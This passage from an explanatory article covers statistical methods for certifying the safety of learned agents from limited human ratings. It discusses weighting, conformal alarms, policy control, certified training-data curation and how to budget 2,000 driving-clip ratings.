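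Weights can correct the uneven sampling if every clip had a known chance of being queried. Suppose the learner always queries the 50 clips near the boundary and queries each of the others with 10% probability. An unsafe clip near the boundary then counts once, and an unsafe clip further inside counts ten times, because the learner skips nine out of ten such clips on average. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) used weights of this kind to train classifiers with a proven limit on the number of labels.

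The weighted estimate is right on average, but *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that the weights add variance. If there is one more unsafe clip among the 950, the true share is 1.1%, but the estimate is 2% if the learner queries that clip and 1% if it doesn't. The weights are also more useful for checking a model than for training one. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that the bias from active sampling can help when a neural network learns from little data.

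Reweighting can't make queries chosen by the straddle rule, LSE or SafeOpt usable for checking the boundary, because these rules always test the option with the highest score and every other option has a query probability of zero. A team that wants to reuse its queries for the check has to randomize the query rule from the start and record the query probabilities.

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) turns such records into a guarantee by adapting the betting argument behind the linear intervals. The gambler now bets that the unsafe share is below the limit. If it isn't, a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check the wealth after every answer and accept the set as soon as it reaches 20.

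For a 1% limit with every clip labelled, the largest permitted bet raises the gambler's wealth to 20 times its starting value after 299 safe answers, but a single unsafe answer reduces it to zero. A bet about half as large needs 601 safe answers to reach the same level, plus about 137 more for each unsafe one.

If the learner may skip clips, the bets have to be smaller. With a minimum query probability of 10%, the wealth can't reach 20 until 2,995 clips have arrived, even if raters call every labelled clip safe. At least 10% of those clips need labels on average, so the total is again about 300. Weighting lets a team reuse active queries, but for a limit as strict as 1% it needs at least as many labels as a plain random check. When Xu and colleagues tested a looser limit of 10%, with labels for 30% of the items, choosing which items to label gave better results than labelling the same number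 at random.

### Calibrating an alarm

Conformal prediction uses the ranks of past cases to make a guarantee about the next one. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, used it to build an alarm from human feedback. A person watches a robot's runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The alarm goes off when the robot later comes within a distance r of any state where the person stopped a run.

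To choose r, the method measures the distance from each of these states to its nearest neighbour among the others. With 25 states, it might set r to the 24th smallest distance. If the next unsafe state comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 26 ranks, so the alarm catches it with probability at least 24/26, or about 92%. The proof doesn't require a model of safety and holds for any distance measure, although a poor one causes more false alarms.

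This guarantee limits the share of unsafe runs that the alarm misses. If 2% of runs are unsafe and the alarm misses at most 10% of those, at most 0.2% of all runs become unsafe without a warning. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% takes at least nine flagged states, and guaranteeing 1% takes at least 99. The guarantee holds on average over repeated calibrations, so an alarm calibrated on one set of 25 states may miss a larger share.

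Feldman and colleagues also used the alarm to switch a quadcopter to a cautious backup mode, which made it safer in tests with 30 flights over six navigation tasks. However, the guarantee covers runs of the original controller, and a robot that reacts to the alarm may reach different states.

### What an average leaves out

If a car meets 1,000 situations a day, a 1% limit still permits ten unsafe ones. They could all be of one kind, such as a child stepping out between parked cars. If one certified clip in 10,000 shows this situation, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. The check therefore provides almost no information about the worst option in the set. Any error that the raters share also carries over into its result.

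The limit applies only to the mix of situations in the sample. Suppose 0.5% of certified clips are unsafe by day and 10% at night. If 5% of the sampled clips are from night driving, just under 1% of all certified clips are unsafe. If the car later drives at night half the time, the unsafe share rises to 5.25%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same problem for conformal methods, which miss more cases than their guarantee allows when harder cases become more common.

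Weighting the calibration data can correct for a known change in the mix of inputs. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), this works only if the same input would still receive the same labels and the calibration data cover every kind of input that occurs after the change. For example, weights can't correct for an increase in snow if none of the sampled clips show it.

The agent can cause such a change itself. If it learns to drive as fast as the certified set allows, it moves towards the boundary, where the mistakes are. In the example with 1,000 certified clips, 1% are unsafe, but an agent that keeps to the 50 clips nearest the boundary is in an unsafe one 20% of the time.

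The method in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the developer being able to calculate how a new agent's choices differ from the old one's, which is often possible. For each action, it caps the ratio of the new agent's probability to the old agent's. Suppose the old agent follows at ten metres in 1% of cases and the new one would do so in 20%. A cap of 5 limits the new agent to about 5%, before the method rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

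The method chooses the cap by starting at the safest value and raising it until the violation rate predicted from the reweighted data is too high. Picking the most ambitious agent that looks safe would favour agents whose risk happens to be underestimated in the data. In three active-learning tests with a violation limit of 20%, violations stayed within the limit while the model's predictions improved.

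The theorem for this method controls the average risk and assumes that the distribution of situations the agent meets doesn't change. Its weights sum over every possible order of the data, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders for 20 rounds. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* that the theorem doesn't cover the approximate weights used in practice. They offer a faster approximation and a limit on risk that holds with high probability instead of on average, but they prove the limit only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

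### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, applied a random check to recordings used to train an agent by imitation. They trained a neural network on comparisons of short segments and used it to rank whole recordings by safety. They then used 200 randomly drawn recordings, each labeled by whether its total cost exceeded a budget, to determine how far down the ranking a training set could go with at most 25% of its recordings unsafe, accepting a 10% chance of a false certificate.

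The procedure first tests the top 15% of the ranking, which contains about 30 of the 200 labelled recordings. This selection passes if no more than about four of them are unsafe. The procedure then tests larger and larger selections, up to the top 70%, and stops at the first failure. Testing in this order lets it use the same labels every time, because it can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first selection that really is too unsafe, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

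It issued a certificate on four of 15 simulated tasks, or six of 20 when a second group of tasks is included. With a limit of 40% unsafe recordings, it issued one on eight of the nine tasks tested. Haroon and Fleming also repeated the random draw of 200 labels thousands of times to see how often certificates were false. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | Draws that gave a false one | Share of certificates that were false |
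|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 100% | 0.3% | under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

The guarantee held on every task, with false certificates in no more than 10% of draws. But on PointGoal2 every certificate was false, because even the safest selection tested was more than 25% unsafe and the few draws that passed did so by chance. Before relying on a certificate, a team should therefore estimate how likely its data were to produce one. The method can do this from the same 200 labels, though it tends to overestimate when certificates are rare.

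The number of labels needed depends on how far the unsafe share of the best selection is below the limit. A 50% chance of certification required 140 labels when 12% of that selection was unsafe, and 1,064 when 21% was. Weighting makes the check require many more labels. Certifying a training set that gives some recordings up to 55 times the weight of others would take about 6,700.

Flipping up to 30% of the comparison labels reduced the purity of the selections by up to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and 38 on the Swimmer task. The rate of false certificates still never exceeded 10%, as the theory predicts, because the comparisons affect only the ranking. A computer generated all the labels, and the 200 used for the check were always correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people doing the check make mistakes.

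The certificate also covers only the recordings. Agents trained with the method kept their average cost within the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, but the trained agent's average cost was 59, against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming therefore tested the trained agents directly and counted the runs that exceeded the budget. With 90% confidence, at most 22% of runs over all tasks exceeded it, compared with 63% for agents trained on all the recordings.

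### Checking while still learning

*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) seeks a guarantee that holds while the learner is still choosing its queries. In the paper's simulated drone race, the safe set contains the states from which a drone can reach a gate ahead of a rival without breaking rules such as an altitude limit. The learner has a pool of 4,000 or 8,000 random states and tests the ones closest to its current boundary. If it settles on a final boundary after testing only a small part of the pool, one more random state would probably not have changed the result. The proof uses this idea to derive an upper limit on the error rate.

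The learner's errors on untested states are unknown, so it needs a separate random set of 93 to 112 labelled states to calibrate its predictions of where those errors are. With about 90% confidence, the share of wrongly classified states was at most 10% when two of the drones' coordinates varied, 17% with three and 21% with four. Of these bounds, 8, 15 and 20 percentage points respectively are a fixed allowance for the calibration.

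One rival method gave an error limit of 5% in every setting, and another, which used the most samples, gave 1.5% or less. However, these limits cover only unsafe states wrongly included in the set, while Deglurkar and colleagues' limit also covers safe states wrongly left out. Querying near the boundary took about as many samples as querying at random but gave more accurate sets.

The algorithm checks the same calibration set after every query and tends to stop once the errors there disappear. This resembles the problem of adding clips until a check passes. Deglurkar and colleagues consider the effect weak because the learner never trains on the calibration set. Freezing the boundary and testing it on 112 new random states would avoid the problem. If the boundary misclassifies at most six of them, the test gives an upper limit on the error rate below 10%, at the same 90% confidence.

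### How to spend 2,000 ratings

Suppose a team can collect 2,000 yes-or-no ratings of driving clips, and a clip counts as safe if at least half of all raters would call it safe. For each rating, the team picks a rater at random from a large pool. It could divide the ratings as follows.

| Ratings | Use | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Noisy bisection at six speeds, 100 ratings each | The position of the boundary, if the model's assumptions hold |
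| 500 | 50 new ratings for each of ten doubtful clips | Which of those ten clips are safe |
| 900 | Three ratings for each of 300 random certified clips | A limit on the unsafe share of the certified set |

**Locating the boundary.** The 100 ratings at each speed are slightly more than the 94 in the earlier noisy bisection example, which assumed that at least 80% of raters judge any clip correctly. Real raters are probably more evenly split near the boundary, so the team should treat the result as a good guess. It can then fit a curve through the six distances to cover the speeds in between.

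The team picks the ten clips near the boundary that matter most for how the car will drive and collects 50 new ratings of each. It ignores earlier ratings and certifies a clip if at least 35 of the 50 raters call it safe. The chance of wrongly certifying any of the ten is then below 5%, and this bound doesn't depend on a model of how clips are related. A clip that 80% of raters consider safe passes 97% of the time, and one that 60% consider safe passes 10% of the time. The team then adjusts the boundary to fit these results and freezes it.

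For the random check, the team draws 300 new clips at random from the agent's own driving inside the certified set. A clip fails if at least two of its three raters call it unsafe. If none fails, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of certified clips would fail the same test. A clip that is only just unsafe fails about half the time, so the upper limit on the share of certified clips that are unsafe is 2%. For clips that nine in ten raters would call unsafe, the limit is about 1%.

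Having three raters judge each clip and taking the majority rating makes the check less sensitive to individual mistakes. If each rater independently has a 1% chance of calling a safe clip "unsafe", rating 900 safe clips once each would produce about nine false failures. Using the same number of ratings to judge 300 safe clips three times each would give a 91% chance of no false failures.

The results for the ten clips and for the random check each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so there is at least a 90% chance that both are right. Lowering the 2% limit to 0.2% would take about 9,000 ratings for the random check alone. A team that doesn't need a verdict on particular clips could move the 500 ratings for doubtful clips to the random check, which would then cover 466 clips and lower the limit from 2% to 1.3%.
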